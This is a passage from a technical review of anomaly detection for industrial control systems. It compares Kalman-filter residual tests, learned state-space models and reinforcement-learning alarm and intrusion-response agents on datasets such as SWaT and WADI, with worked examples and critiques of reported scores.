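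None of these variances depends on the readings, so for a fixed linear model an engineer can calculate the settled values once and store them. This matters for small controllers because updating the covariances takes the most computation in each step, according to *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing*. Murguia and Ruths (2017) use the settled values throughout *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*. They note that if the noise is not Gaussian, the Kalman filter is still the best linear estimator, although a nonlinear one might do better.

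### Testing a single innovation

If the model is right, the innovation has mean zero and covariance Σₜ. Multiplying it by Σₜ^(−1/2) turns it into m independent standard normal numbers. The sum of their squares is the anomaly score:

sₜ = rₜᵀ Σₜ⁻¹ rₜ.

A sum of m squared independent standard normals follows the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, which has mean m and variance 2m. A threshold at the 99th percentile therefore gives a false-alarm probability of 1% per sample. Shi and colleagues score the residuals of neural networks in nearly the same way, but they must estimate the covariance from past errors, while the filter gets it from the model.

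In the example, an innovation of 5 millimetres scores 5²/4 = 6.25. For one sensor, the chi-squared limit is 3.84 at 95% and 6.63 at 99%. The reading would set off an alarm if the operators accept false alarms on 5% of samples, but not if they accept them on only 1%.

At one sample a second, even a 1% false alarm rate means one every 100 seconds on average. To get that down to one a day, the limit has to rise to about 19, and the innovation then has to reach nearly 9 millimetres to trigger an alarm.

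Pooling many sensors in one score can also hide a large error on one of them. For 25 sensors, the number Feng and Tian count in SWaT, the 99% limit is 44.3. An innovation of four standard deviations on one sensor adds 16 to the score. If the innovations are uncorrelated, the other 24 sensors add about 24, for a total of around 40. This is below the limit, so the alarm would usually not go off.

### Adding up the evidence over time

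Testing each sample separately wastes information. Suppose the level sensor freezes while a steady inflow raises the tank by 2 millimetres per sample. Each prediction adds 2 millimetres to the estimate, and each correction pulls the estimate halfway back to the frozen reading. The innovation settles at −4 millimetres, where the two effects cancel. Every sample then scores 4²/4 = 4, which is below the 99% limit of 6.63. About 5% of normal samples score 4 or more, so one such score is unremarkable, but a long unbroken run of them would be very unlikely in normal operation.

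The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can run on these scores just as it runs on an autoencoder's errors:

cₜ = max(0, cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − b).

Here b is the allowance, and the total returns to zero after each alarm. With an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 10, the lasting innovation adds 2 per sample, so the total reaches 12 and triggers the alarm on the sixth sample. If the count starts when the sensor freezes, with the estimate equal to the frozen reading, the alarm comes on the eighth sample because the innovation takes a few samples to build up.

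The allowance must be larger than m, the average score in normal operation. Otherwise the total drifts upwards even on normal data and eventually triggers an alarm. Murguia and Ruths prove that any allowance above m prevents this. An allowance only just above m makes the test sensitive to small changes, but also to small mistakes in the noise model.

Choosing a threshold for the CUSUM is harder than for the chi-squared test, because successive totals depend on one another. Engineers usually find it through extensive simulation, according to *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais, 2019). Murguia and Ruths calculate it instead. They divide the range from zero to the threshold into narrow bands and use the chi-squared distribution to find the probability of moving from each band to every other. From those probabilities they calculate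 the average number of samples before a false alarm, then adjust the threshold until that average is what the operator wants.

Neither test detects a fixed offset well in this example. If the sensor suddenly reads 5 millimetres too high, the innovations are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, because each correction moves the estimate halfway to the false reading. The CUSUM total peaks at 4.25, and the filter soon treats the false reading as the true level. With one sensor and a level that can wander freely, the data can't distinguish a jump in the water level from a jump in the sensor's error. A second level sensor would make them distinguishable, and a model that ties the level closely to measured flows might too. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can still avoid triggering either test, as Murguia and Ruths show.

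### Filters for nonlinear plants

Tanks are not linear even in the simplest case, because the outflow through an opening at the bottom rises with the square root of the level. Chamanbaz and colleagues model the first of two connected tanks as

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + T(1.75 uₜ − 0.1544 √hₜ),

where h is the level, with 1 as the maximum, u is the pump rate and T is the time step. With T = 1, a small error in the estimated level shrinks by about 8% per step when the tank is nearly full (h = 0.95) and by about 15% when it is a quarter full. A fixed F can be right for one of these levels but not for both.

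The extended Kalman filter predicts with the nonlinear equations. To update the covariances, it replaces F and H with the slopes of those equations at the current estimate, recalculated at every step. *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) combines this filter with a chi-squared test to detect false sensor data in control systems. Because the test is a fixed calculation, a utility can give a regulator a cryptographic proof that it ran the test correctly, without revealing the plant's data.

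The unscented Kalman filter replaces slopes with a small set of points around the current estimate, typically 2n + 1 for a state of n numbers. It passes each point through the nonlinear equations and calculates a new mean and covariance from the results. A particle filter carries a large number of random guesses about the state and weights each by how well it predicts the latest readings. It can represent distributions that are far from Gaussian, such as a state that is probably in one of two operating modes, but each guess needs its own prediction. All three filters still need somebody to supply the equations. They are also approximations in practice, so the false-alarm rate from the chi-squared table becomes approximate too.

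### Learning the model with neural networks

Writing those equations for a whole plant takes deep knowledge of the process, and the people building the detector often can't see the control logic, for security or privacy reasons. Feng and Tian (2021), who worked at Siemens, a company that builds control systems, raise both problems in *Time Series Anomaly Detection for Cyber-physical Systems via Neural System Identification*. Their method, NSIBF (neural system identification and Bayesian filtering), learns the state-space model from normal data and then runs a filter on it.

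NSIBF uses three networks. The first compresses the sensor readings into a hidden state, and another rebuilds the readings from that state, so together they form an autoencoder. The remaining network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and from a summary that an LSTM makes of recent readings and actuator settings. Feng and Tian train all three together to minimise

0.45 × reconstruction error + 0.45 × prediction error + 0.1 × change in the hidden state.

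The last term discourages the hidden state from jumping between samples. After training, they run the networks on held-out normal data and use the covariance of the state-prediction errors as Q and the covariance of the reconstruction errors as R. An unscented filter then predicts and corrects the state. The anomaly score is the square root of the quadratic form used in the chi-squared test.

In a small simulation, Feng and Tian generated a noisy sine wave and, for 100 of every 1,000 samples, raised the standard deviation of the process noise from 0.1 to 0.6 without changing the wave's expected path. The filter's score picked out these stretches easily. The plain reconstruction and prediction errors of the same networks did much worse, probably because the networks tend to follow the noise.

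The main tests used SWaT, WADI and PUMP. PUMP is a five-month recording from a small town's water pumps, with 44 sensors sampled once a minute. For SWaT and WADI, only one sample in five was kept, and the first network received a minute of readings at a time. The table compares the F1 scores with those of OmniAnomaly, a variational network that was the strongest of the seven outside methods.

| Method | PUMP | WADI | SWaT |
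|---|---|---|---|
| NSIBF networks, reconstruction error | 0.827 | 0.615 | 0.800 |
| NSIBF networks, prediction error | 0.845 | 0.769 | 0.815 |
| NSIBF with the filter | 0.912 | 0.901 | 0.919 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.854 |

The first three rows are the most informative because they use identical networks and differ only in how they treat the output. Adding the filter improves on the prediction error by 0.067 on PUMP, 0.132 on WADI and 0.104 on SWaT. These gains are good evidence for tracking uncertainty, and better evidence than the narrower lead over OmniAnomaly, which is a different network designed by someone else.

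The absolute scores greatly overstate NSIBF's performance, though. Feng and Tian count every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them, so a single alarm during SWaT's ten-hour attack counts as detecting all ten hours. They also pick the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data, which nobody can do in a working plant. These scores can't be compared with the sample-by-sample F1 scores of Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoders. Feng and Tian also left out WADI's last day because the plant had changed its operating mode, so the results don't show how NSIBF handles such a change.

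Their way of choosing the size of the networks is more realistic. A plant has few real attacks to tune on, so they took held-out normal data and replaced some of the samples with random values, drawn uniformly from each sensor's normal range extended slightly at both ends. They made 20 such datasets, with between 0 and 95% of the samples replaced, and kept the network that did best across all of them. That network generally did well on the real anomalies too.

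In a successor from April 2026, *A Neural Network-Enhanced Kalman Filter for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Ma, Xu and colleagues keep the three networks but train a fourth to produce the gain K directly, which gives up part of what makes a filter attractive. The method's average F1 across four datasets was 0.935, compared with 0.918 for NSIBF and 0.938 for the best rival, a network without a filter. Only one of the datasets, PUMP, comes from an industrial process. The others cover computer servers and NASA telemetry.

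The new filter no longer tracks the covariance of its estimate, so its score uses one fixed covariance from the training data and doesn't reflect changes in uncertainty over time. It cuts detection time by a factor of more than 100 compared with NSIBF, mainly by splitting a recording into 32 pieces and processing them in parallel. This helps with archived data but much less with a live plant, where the next sample hasn't arrived yet.

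### Comparing distributions instead of samples

A 2026 method returns to a linear model and gets its gains from the scoring rule. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* estimates the matrices F, B and H and both noise covariances from seven days of attack-free recordings for SWaT and 14 for WADI. It uses N4SID, an established algorithm that fits a linear state-space model to input and output data without physical equations. The resulting state has 12 numbers for SWaT and 25 for WADI.

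A settled Kalman filter then produces innovations. The detector collects the last 60, calculates their mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, and measures how far that distribution is from the expected one, which has mean zero and covariance Σ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has an exact formula when both distributions are Gaussian:

D = ½ [ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ̂) − p + μ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹μ̂ + ln(det Σ / det Σ̂) ],

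where p is the number of signals, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and det is its determinant. D is zero when the two distributions match. The term with μ̂ grows when the innovations drift to one side. The other terms respond when they become more variable, less variable or differently correlated.

The divergence also detects reduced variation, which the chi-squared and CUSUM tests miss. In the tank example the innovation variance should be 4. If the innovations in a window average zero but have a variance of only 1, their chi-squared scores average 0.25, well below normal, and neither test will raise an alarm. The divergence is ½ (0.25 − 1 + ln 4), or 0.32, which is evidence that something has changed, perhaps because someone has replaced the readings with a smoothed copy. The divergence also detects changes in correlation. If two sensors normally have unrelated innovations and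 these suddenly show a correlation of 0.8, the divergence is 0.51, even though each sensor looks normal alone.

The threshold is the 99th percentile of the divergence on attack-free validation data. These are the results, alongside those of TranAD, a transformer network that came second in the comparison:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, divergence | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.832 |
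| SWaT, TranAD | 0.885 | 0.772 | 0.825 |
| WADI, divergence | 0.785 | 0.505 | 0.615 |
| WADI, TranAD | 0.751 | 0.501 | 0.602 |

The lead over TranAD is small. The strength of the comparison is also unclear, since PCA scores only 0.651 on SWaT here, whereas Kravchik and Shabtai got 0.817 to 0.879 with it. Their simple autoencoder also had higher F1 scores than the divergence method on both datasets, although the test settings differ.

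The low false alarm rate is more impressive. Assuming the usual share of attack samples in each dataset, the reported precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 1.0% of normal samples on SWaT and 0.9% on WADI, very close to the intended 1%. Fährmann and colleagues also set the threshold of their LSTM variational autoencoder to flag 1%, but it flagged roughly 4% on SWaT.

The other clear advantage of Bayesian filtering is speed. Each step took 0.12 milliseconds on a desktop processor, against 75.30 for TranAD, though the filter would run more slowly on a PLC. In one SWaT attack that slowly manipulated a water level, the filter raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88 for TranAD.

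On WADI, the paper uses 127 signals but only 60 innovations per window, which is too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size. At least 68 directions of variation have an estimated variance of zero, and a small constant, 0.0001, has to fill in these zeros for the formula to work. The detector can therefore assess only part of the correlation structure it is meant to monitor. The paper itself attributes the lower score on WADI to three very subtle attacks and to innovations that are not quite Gaussian.

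### Real plants are neither linear nor Gaussian

The standard objection to Bayesian filtering is that its guarantees rest on assumptions that real plants don't meet. Valves open and close, pumps switch on and off, and noise comes in bursts. A model that handles all this can also cost more to build than the detector is worth.

The objection that a plant model takes too much work to build is now much weaker. N4SID needed only recordings of normal operation, as an autoencoder does, and its linear model was competitive with neural networks on SWaT. Successive innovations showed no significant correlation at delays of one to 20 samples; such correlation would have been a sign of a poor model. But this check covered normal steady operation, and according to the paper, large changes of operating mode may cause false alarms for a while. NSIBF can learn more complicated behaviour, but its model can't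 be interpreted physically, and the chi-squared table no longer gives a dependable threshold.

A learned model can also make detection worse if it is trained badly. Ma and colleagues did this deliberately by putting too much weight on a smooth hidden state during training. Both of their scoring rules performed worse as a result. The one that used the covariance declined more, with missed anomalies as well as false alarms, so using a wrong estimate of uncertainty may be worse than using none.

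The Gaussian assumption matters most for the thresholds, because a low false-alarm rate depends on the far tail of the noise distribution, where real noise is least likely to be Gaussian. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* that the actual false-alarm rate can be significantly higher than the intended one. They set a threshold that keeps the rate below the chosen value for any noise with given moments, such as mean and covariance.

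The simplest bound of this kind is that the score sₜ exceeds a limit α with probability at most m/α, because sₜ is never negative and has mean m for any noise with the right covariance. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for one sensor this way raises the limit from 6.63 to 100. In the tank example, the innovation would have to reach 20 millimetres instead of 5.2 before the alarm sounds, making the detector far too insensitive for most plants.

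Knowing more about the noise helps in setting the threshold. *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses the noise's higher moments, which describe how heavy the tails are. If the fourth moment is known and equals that of Gaussian noise, a similar bound lowers the limit to 17.3, or an innovation of 8.3 millimetres. Other researchers have fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the noise and calculated the threshold from that.

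Most plants will probably do better with the divergence method's simpler remedy of keeping the filter and setting the threshold from held-out normal data. The false-alarm rate is then measured, as it is for an autoencoder, and holds only while the plant keeps running as it did in those data. The chi-squared table still gives engineers a useful way to check the model before any attack. If a threshold taken from the table for a 1% false-alarm rate flags 5% of the samples in a normal recording, or flags them in long runs, the model or its noise covariances are wrong.

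## The case for reinforcement learning: treat each alarm as a decision with costs

The thresholds described so far control only false alarms and ignore the harm from missed attacks. The two mistakes are rarely equally serious. A false alarm may waste half an hour of an operator's time, while a missed attack could flood a tank or wreck a pump. With reinforcement learning (RL), the designer assigns a penalty to each mistake and trains a decision rule to keep the total penalty low.

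The process behind a series of measurements also shifts over time, as Wu and Ortiz (2021) point out in *RLAD*. They present RL as a way for a detector to keep adapting from experience.

### Detection as a series of decisions

RL has its own vocabulary, and RLAD applies it to detection in the usual way:

- The state s is the information available at one moment. In RLAD it is the last 25 readings.
- The action a is the choice to make. Here 1 means raising an alarm about the latest reading and 0 means staying silent.
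- The reward r is a number that grades the action afterwards.
- The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value. Wu and Ortiz use 0.8 on one dataset and 0.98 on another, so a reward ten steps ahead keeps 11% or 82% of its value.
- The policy is the rule that turns each state into an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

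The program that acts and learns is the agent. RLAD's agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, training moves that estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action taken there. During training the agent sometimes acts at random, to find out what the other choice would have earned. Once trained, it takes the action with the higher Q-value.

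### When an alarm pays

Wu and Ortiz chose these rewards, and some later designs copied them:

| | Anomaly | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | +5 | −1 |
| Silence | −5 | +1 |

If the probability of an anomaly is p, the expected reward is 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1 for an alarm and −5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 6p for silence. The alarm is the better choice when 6p − 1 > 1 − 6p, or p > 1/6. At p = 0.3, for instance, the expected reward is 0.8 for an alarm and −0.8 for silence.

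Only the differences within each column matter. The wrong choice scores 10 points less than the right one during an anomaly and 2 points less in normal operation, so raising an alarm is the better choice when the probability of an anomaly is above 2/(2 + 10), or one in six. If a missed attack at some plant did 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, that threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

Rare anomalies make these rewards hard to learn from. In one of RLAD's test datasets, only 0.28% of the readings are anomalies, so an agent that never raises an alarm earns 0.98 points per reading, while a perfect one earns 1.01. Wu and Ortiz therefore score the data with another algorithm first, then start training on equal numbers of samples with the highest scores, the lowest scores and scores near the middle.

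### Does an alarm change anything?

None of this arithmetic needs RL. Anyone with a good estimate of p can apply the one-in-six rule directly. RL is designed for problems in which an action affects what happens next, and an alarm on a screen doesn't change the next sensor reading. The Q-value shows why this matters:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

If the next state doesn't depend on the action, the second term is the same whether or not the agent raises an alarm. It cancels when the agent compares the two actions, leaving only the immediate reward.

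In a contextual bandit, actions affect the reward but not the next situation, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. Labels make the problem simpler, because each label shows what both actions would have earned. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls learning offline from such full feedback cost-sensitive classification. An ordinary classifier can do this, with no discount factor or random actions, if its training counts a missed anomaly five times as heavily as a false alarm.

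Using RL anyway can make learning harder. With a discount factor of 0.98 and nearly all readings normal, discounted future rewards total about 49 points whatever the agent does now. On a normal reading, the network must therefore learn a value of about 50 for staying silent and about 48 for raising an alarm, although only the difference of 2 matters for the decision.

The argument for RL holds where actions affect what happens next. Asking an expert for a label changes what the detector learns, and restarting a machine may remove an intruder. In a live plant, raising an alarm can also affect what the detector learns, because operators investigate alarms but seldom check quiet periods. The detector then gets feedback on its false alarms but not on its misses, unless someone deliberately inspects some of the quiet periods. How much RL adds therefore depends on which decision a study uses it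 for.

### Waiting for more evidence

Power grids provide an early case in which the future term doesn't cancel. Kurt, Ogundijo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid*, trained an agent that at each step either declares an attack, which ends the episode, or waits for another set of measurements. A false alarm costs 1 and each step of delay after an attack begins costs c, so the aim is to minimise

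P(false alarm) + c · E[delay].

With c = 0.02, one false alarm is penalized as much as 50 steps of delay, and with c = 0.2, as much as five steps. Waiting doesn't affect the grid, but it lets the detector collect more evidence, which it can't do after declaring an attack.

At each step, the agent receives from a Kalman filter the sum of squared differences between the meter readings and the values implied by the filter's corrected estimate. Kurt and colleagues sort this sum into one of four bands and use the bands from the four most recent steps as the state. With 4⁴ = 256 possible states and two actions, a table of 512 numbers holds everything the agent learns. RL can also tune a filter's threshold, but here the agent itself decides whether to raise an alarm.

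Kurt and colleagues trained the agent on 800,000 simulated episodes, using weak attacks so that it would become sensitive to small deviations. They tested it on a simulated grid with 14 nodes and 23 meters against eight kinds of attack, some of which were not used in training. They counted an attack as detected if the alarm came within ten steps.

With c = 0.2, the agent caught every attack of six kinds. It also caught 98% of attacks that disconnected power lines and 97.6% of attacks that used false readings built to agree with the grid's equations. With c = 0.02, the last figure fell to 94.5%, but the average time to a false alarm rose from about 947,000 steps to 7.9 million, or from 11 days to 92 days at one step a second.

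These results come from favourable conditions. The simulator provided labels for when each attack began, and the filter had the right equations for the simulated grid. The two other detectors tested each sample separately, so they couldn't use evidence that builds up over time. Kurt and colleagues don't include a CUSUM test, which they argue needs a model of the attack. But the version that Murguia and Ruths run on a filter's scores doesn't need one, and would have made a fairer comparison. The study shows that learning when to stop works well in simulation, but not that it works better than a simple running total such as CUSUM.

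### Asking an expert for labels

RLAD combines RL with active learning, in which a program chooses samples for a person to label. After each round of training, it picks the unlabelled samples with the smallest gap between the two Q-values, |Q(s, 0) − Q(s, 1)|, because those are the closest decisions. An expert labels between one and ten of them, and another algorithm spreads the labels to similar samples. The rewards come from these labels. Wu and Ortiz assume the expert never makes a mistake, which is optimistic for a plant where a stuck sensor and a replayed reading look the same.

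None of the three test datasets came from a control system. They were Yahoo login traffic (A1), artificial series from Yahoo (A2) and performance measurements from internet companies (KPI). On A1, RLAD reached an F1 of 0.708 with 1% of the samples labelled, compared with 0.446 for the best method without labels. It classified every A2 sample correctly. On KPI, it reached 0.778 with 0.1% of the samples labelled (about 3,000), compared with at most 0.177 for methods without labels.

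A few labels clearly helped, but it is less clear that RL did. In RLAD, a fixed rule chooses which samples to label, and the agent only decides whether to raise an alarm, which is where RL has the least to offer. Wu and Ortiz don't compare RLAD with an ordinary classifier that uses the same queries and 5-to-1 weighting.

Letting RL choose the queries might not add much either. *Reinforced Meta Active Learning* (2022) acknowledges that an agent's choice of samples changes the model and so affects its later predictions. It still tries a contextual bandit, arguing that each state depends mostly on the incoming sample and that samples arrive independently. Samples are not independent in a plant, where each reading closely tracks the one before.

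Two 2025 successors add a variational autoencoder. Golchin and Rekabdar (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in Time Series Data Using Reinforcement Learning*, add its reconstruction error to the reward, to encourage the agent to explore suspicious samples that nobody has labelled. Their method is called RLVAL. Golchin, Rekabdar and Liu (2025), in *DRTA*, return to RLAD's four rewards and scale the error:

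total reward = classification reward + λ · reconstruction error.

The weight λ rises when the agent's reward for an episode falls short of a target, and drops when the reward exceeds it. These are the F1 scores on Yahoo A1:

| | 1% labelled | 5% labelled | 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAD, Wu and Ortiz | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.797 |
| RLVAL, Golchin and Rekabdar | 0.834 | 0.872 | 0.921 |
| DRTA, Golchin and colleagues | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.666 |

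The reconstruction error in DRTA's formula is the same whether the agent raises an alarm or stays silent, so it can't change which action is better. Any benefit from including it must come indirectly, through its effect on training.

DRTA's recall also falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.5 as the labels increase, which is odd because more labels should help, or at least do no harm. Such round figures suggest that the scores are based on only a few anomalies. The baselines' scores are inconsistent too. Deep SAD, an older method that also uses a few labels, scores 0.042 on A1 with 1% labelled according to Wu and Ortiz, and 0.594 according to Golchin and colleagues. A gap that large makes it hard to trust the ranking of any of these methods.

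In January 2026, some of the same researchers added a language model. Golchin, Rekabdar and Justo (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, give the model each window of readings as text and ask for a severity Φ(s) between 0 and 1. The reward then becomes

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This form, known as potential-based shaping, can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the method reached an F1 of 0.741 on Yahoo A1, against 0.723 for the best competing method. On SMD, which has 38 signals from each of 28 computer servers, it scored 0.530 against 0.511.

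Replacing Llama with GPT-3.5 cut the Yahoo score to 0.137, because only 7% of the alarms were right. If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, fully trained agents should behave much the same whichever language model supplies the severities. So either training stopped far short of the best policy or the results vary a lot between runs. A current language model might give better severities than these two older ones, but it wouldn't remove this problem. The new score on A1 is also below the group's earlier score for RLVAL on the same dataset.

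None of these four studies shows that the approach works on a plant's telemetry. The SMD dataset comes closest because it has many related signals, but scores on it are much lower than on Yahoo's single signals.

### Choosing among detectors on SWaT

*Time Series Anomaly Detection via Reinforcement Learning-Based Model Selection* (Zhang, Wu and Boulet, 2022) tests RL on SWaT in a different role, choosing which detector to follow. Five detectors, including USAD and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around normal samples, are trained on the seven days of normal data. A DQN then picks one at each step. Its state includes how far the selected detector's score is from its threshold and how many of the five agree. The rewards are +1 for a correct alarm, +0.1 for correctly staying silent, −0.4 for a false alarm and −1.5 for a miss. These rewards differ from RLAD's,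 but the break-even probability is again 0.5/(0.5 + 2.5) = 1/6.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 75.39% | 63.71% | 69.01% |
| USAD | 71.08% | 63.86% | 67.27% |
| RL selection, average of ten runs | 81.05% | 60.87% | 69.45% |

RL selection raises F1 by 0.44 points over the best single detector, less than half the standard deviation between runs (1.03 points). It reduces false alarms. Judging by the figures and SWaT's share of attacks, it flags about 1.9% of normal samples, compared with 2.8% for the SVM. But it misses more attack samples than any of the five detectors does on its own.

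Zhang and colleagues also varied the penalties, which shows how costs translate into behaviour. The break-even column assumes that the rewards for right answers stayed the same:

| Penalty for a miss | Penalty for a false alarm | Break-even | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 9% | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 17% | 81.1% | 60.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 26% | 89.4% | 59.3% |

As the penalty for false alarms increases relative to the penalty for missed anomalies, precision rises by 15 points and recall drops by less than four. Recall has little room to improve because the agent can't raise an alarm that none of the five detectors raises. An operator could therefore use the penalties to balance false alarms against missed anomalies. This is the argument for RL, though an ordinary threshold on a combined score would offer similar control.

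The labels are a bigger problem. The normal recording contains no attacks, so the rewards for catching or missing one must have come from the four-day test recording. Zhang and colleagues don't describe setting part of it aside, so they may have tested the agent on the same attacks it trained on. They also set every detector's threshold to flag the top 12% of scores because they knew that about 12% of the samples were attacks. Operators of a working plant wouldn't know in advance which samples were attacks or what share of them were.

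This design also doesn't make much use of RL. All five detectors run on every sample anyway, so the choice of which one to follow changes nothing in the plant. A classifier that received all five scores could learn from the same labels and would be the natural comparison. The choice would matter if a small controller could run only one detector at a time, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

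### Responding to an intrusion

The choice of action matters most when someone has to respond to an alarm. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend an emulated network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. At each 30-second step, the agent can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset restarts the target and changes its password and network address, which shuts the attacker out but may interrupt the plant's operation.

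Each step costs 10 for every tank process that the attacker has corrupted, and up to 3.5 for every computer, depending on how far the attacker has got. Resetting a computer costs 2 and resetting a process costs 3. A fixed probability threshold can't determine when to reset a process, because the decision also depends on how many steps remain and whether the attacker still controls a computer. With one step remaining, a reset is worthwhile if the probability of corruption is above 30%. With ten steps remaining, that threshold falls to 3%, because corruption lasts until a reset and could cost up to 100. If the attacker still controls a computer, it may be better to reset that first, since the attacker could corrupt the process again straight away.

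The agent receives six counts of network packets per step and no sensor readings, so it can complement a telemetry detector but not replace one. In the best version, a particle filter keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got, and the agent acts on a summary of them. Le and Stadler trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Training took about an hour on a laptop processor and needed no expert labels, because the simulator provided the true state and could calculate the costs.

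One comparison tests whether looking ahead helps. It compares the RL agent with a simpler rule that also uses estimated probabilities, but resets a component only when the expected cost of the component's present condition exceeds a threshold based on the cost of the reset. In simulation, the RL agent had consistently lower costs than this rule against three types of attacker. On the emulated network, the RL agent's costs were close to those of an agent trained with full knowledge of the system's state. This is the best evidence here that RL can add something a weighted classifier can't, although tuning the simpler rule's thresholds might have narrowed the gap.

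The agent's knowledge of its opponent limits how far the result applies to real plants. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the filter updates its estimates using a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real plant wouldn't have. Le and Stadler also had too little data to model the traffic fully. They recorded 40,000 steps over 14 days, but they calculate that a full model would need about 100 million, which would take 95 years to collect at that pace, so they assumed that the traffic depends only on the attacker's latest action.

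Le and Stadler haven't tested other networks or other kinds of attack, and they leave operational safety to future work. That is a serious gap for an agent that can restart a running process. Pogorelec suggests that plants could adopt one part without RL, by showing operators the probability that an intruder has taken over each computer and letting them decide whether to restart it.

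## The case for combining the methods

Autoencoders, Bayesian filters and reinforcement learning can also work as three stages of one detector. An autoencoder or a Kalman filter turns each reading into a residual. A Bayesian update then combines successive residuals into a probability that something is wrong, and a reinforcement learning agent sets the probability at which the alarm sounds. A plain autoencoder keeps no record of earlier windows, so the Bayesian update carries that evidence forward. The update doesn't account for the harm done by false alarms and missed anomalies, so the agent does this when it sets the threshold.

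Parts of this chain already exist. NSIBF runs a Bayesian filter on the output of neural networks. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) feeds the probabilities from a Bayesian update into a deep Q-network, which uses them to choose its next action.

### How evidence adds up

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability of an anomaly divided by the probability of normal operation. Each new sample multiplies them:

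new odds = old odds × P(sample | anomaly) / P(sample | normal).

Suppose the probability of an anomaly starts at 1%, and several samples in a row are each ten times likelier under an anomaly than in normal operation:

| Suspicious samples | Odds | Probability of an anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

With RLAD's rewards, an alarm pays when the probability is above one in six, so it would come at the second sample.

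A starting probability of 1% is too high for most plants, but using a much lower one delays the alarm by only a few samples. With a starting probability of one in a million, the probability reaches 50% after six suspicious samples instead of two.

The factor of ten is harder to justify because it requires an assumption about what anomalies look like. Normal recordings only show how likely a sample is in normal operation. A classifier trained on simulated anomalies can supply the ratio if the user corrects for the share of anomalies in its training data. A confidence of 91% corresponds to a ratio of about 10 if half the training samples were anomalies, but about 91 if only a tenth were.

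The update also assumes that the plant's condition never changes, so a long quiet period makes the detector slow to react. If normal-looking samples are half as likely during an anomaly as during normal operation, then after 100 of them the detector needs 33 suspicious samples in a row to raise the probability of an anomaly above 50%. Exponential forgetting shortens this delay by giving old evidence less weight. If the detector keeps 90% of the accumulated change in the log odds at each step, five suspicious samples are enough.

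### When readings repeat the same evidence

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each sample adds independent evidence. Successive plant readings often don't, because one harmless disturbance, such as a pump running roughly for a minute, can produce 60 unusual residuals.

Suppose that another suspicious sample immediately follows 50% of suspicious samples in normal operation and 80% during an anomaly. The first suspicious sample still multiplies the odds of an anomaly by 10, but each consecutive one after it multiplies them by only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Over three samples, the probability of an anomaly then rises to 9%, 14% and 21%, rather than the 9%, 50% and 91% obtained by multiplying the odds by 10 each time. If the later samples merely repeat the first, the probability should stay at 9%.

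In *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, Trick and Rothkopf (2021) found the same pattern when several classifiers judge one example. The more their outputs correlate, the less combining them should reduce uncertainty, and if the correlation is 1, combining them shouldn't reduce uncertainty at all.

Correlated residuals are a practical problem. *COGNOS* found significant correlation over time in the errors of TimesNet, a neural network, on SWaT. According to *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), residuals can depend on one another even without an attack, so calculations that assume independence give the wrong false-alarm rate. Its remedy is to simulate the system for a long time at many thresholds and record the false-alarm rate at each.

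*Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) gives a correction for a version of the CUSUM test that looks for one change in a recording's average. The threshold should be multiplied by

√(1 + 2 Σ ρₕ),

where ρₕ is the correlation between noise values h samples apart. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the threshold must rise by a factor of 4.4. Sixty such readings say about as much about the average as three independent ones. The catch is that the correlations are hard to estimate in practice.

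A better plant model reduces the correlation between prediction errors that makes accumulating evidence risky. On SWaT in steady operation, the linear filter built with N4SID left no significant correlation between its prediction errors (innovations), so accumulating evidence would be safer with that filter than with TimesNet.

### An adaptive threshold for a Kalman filter

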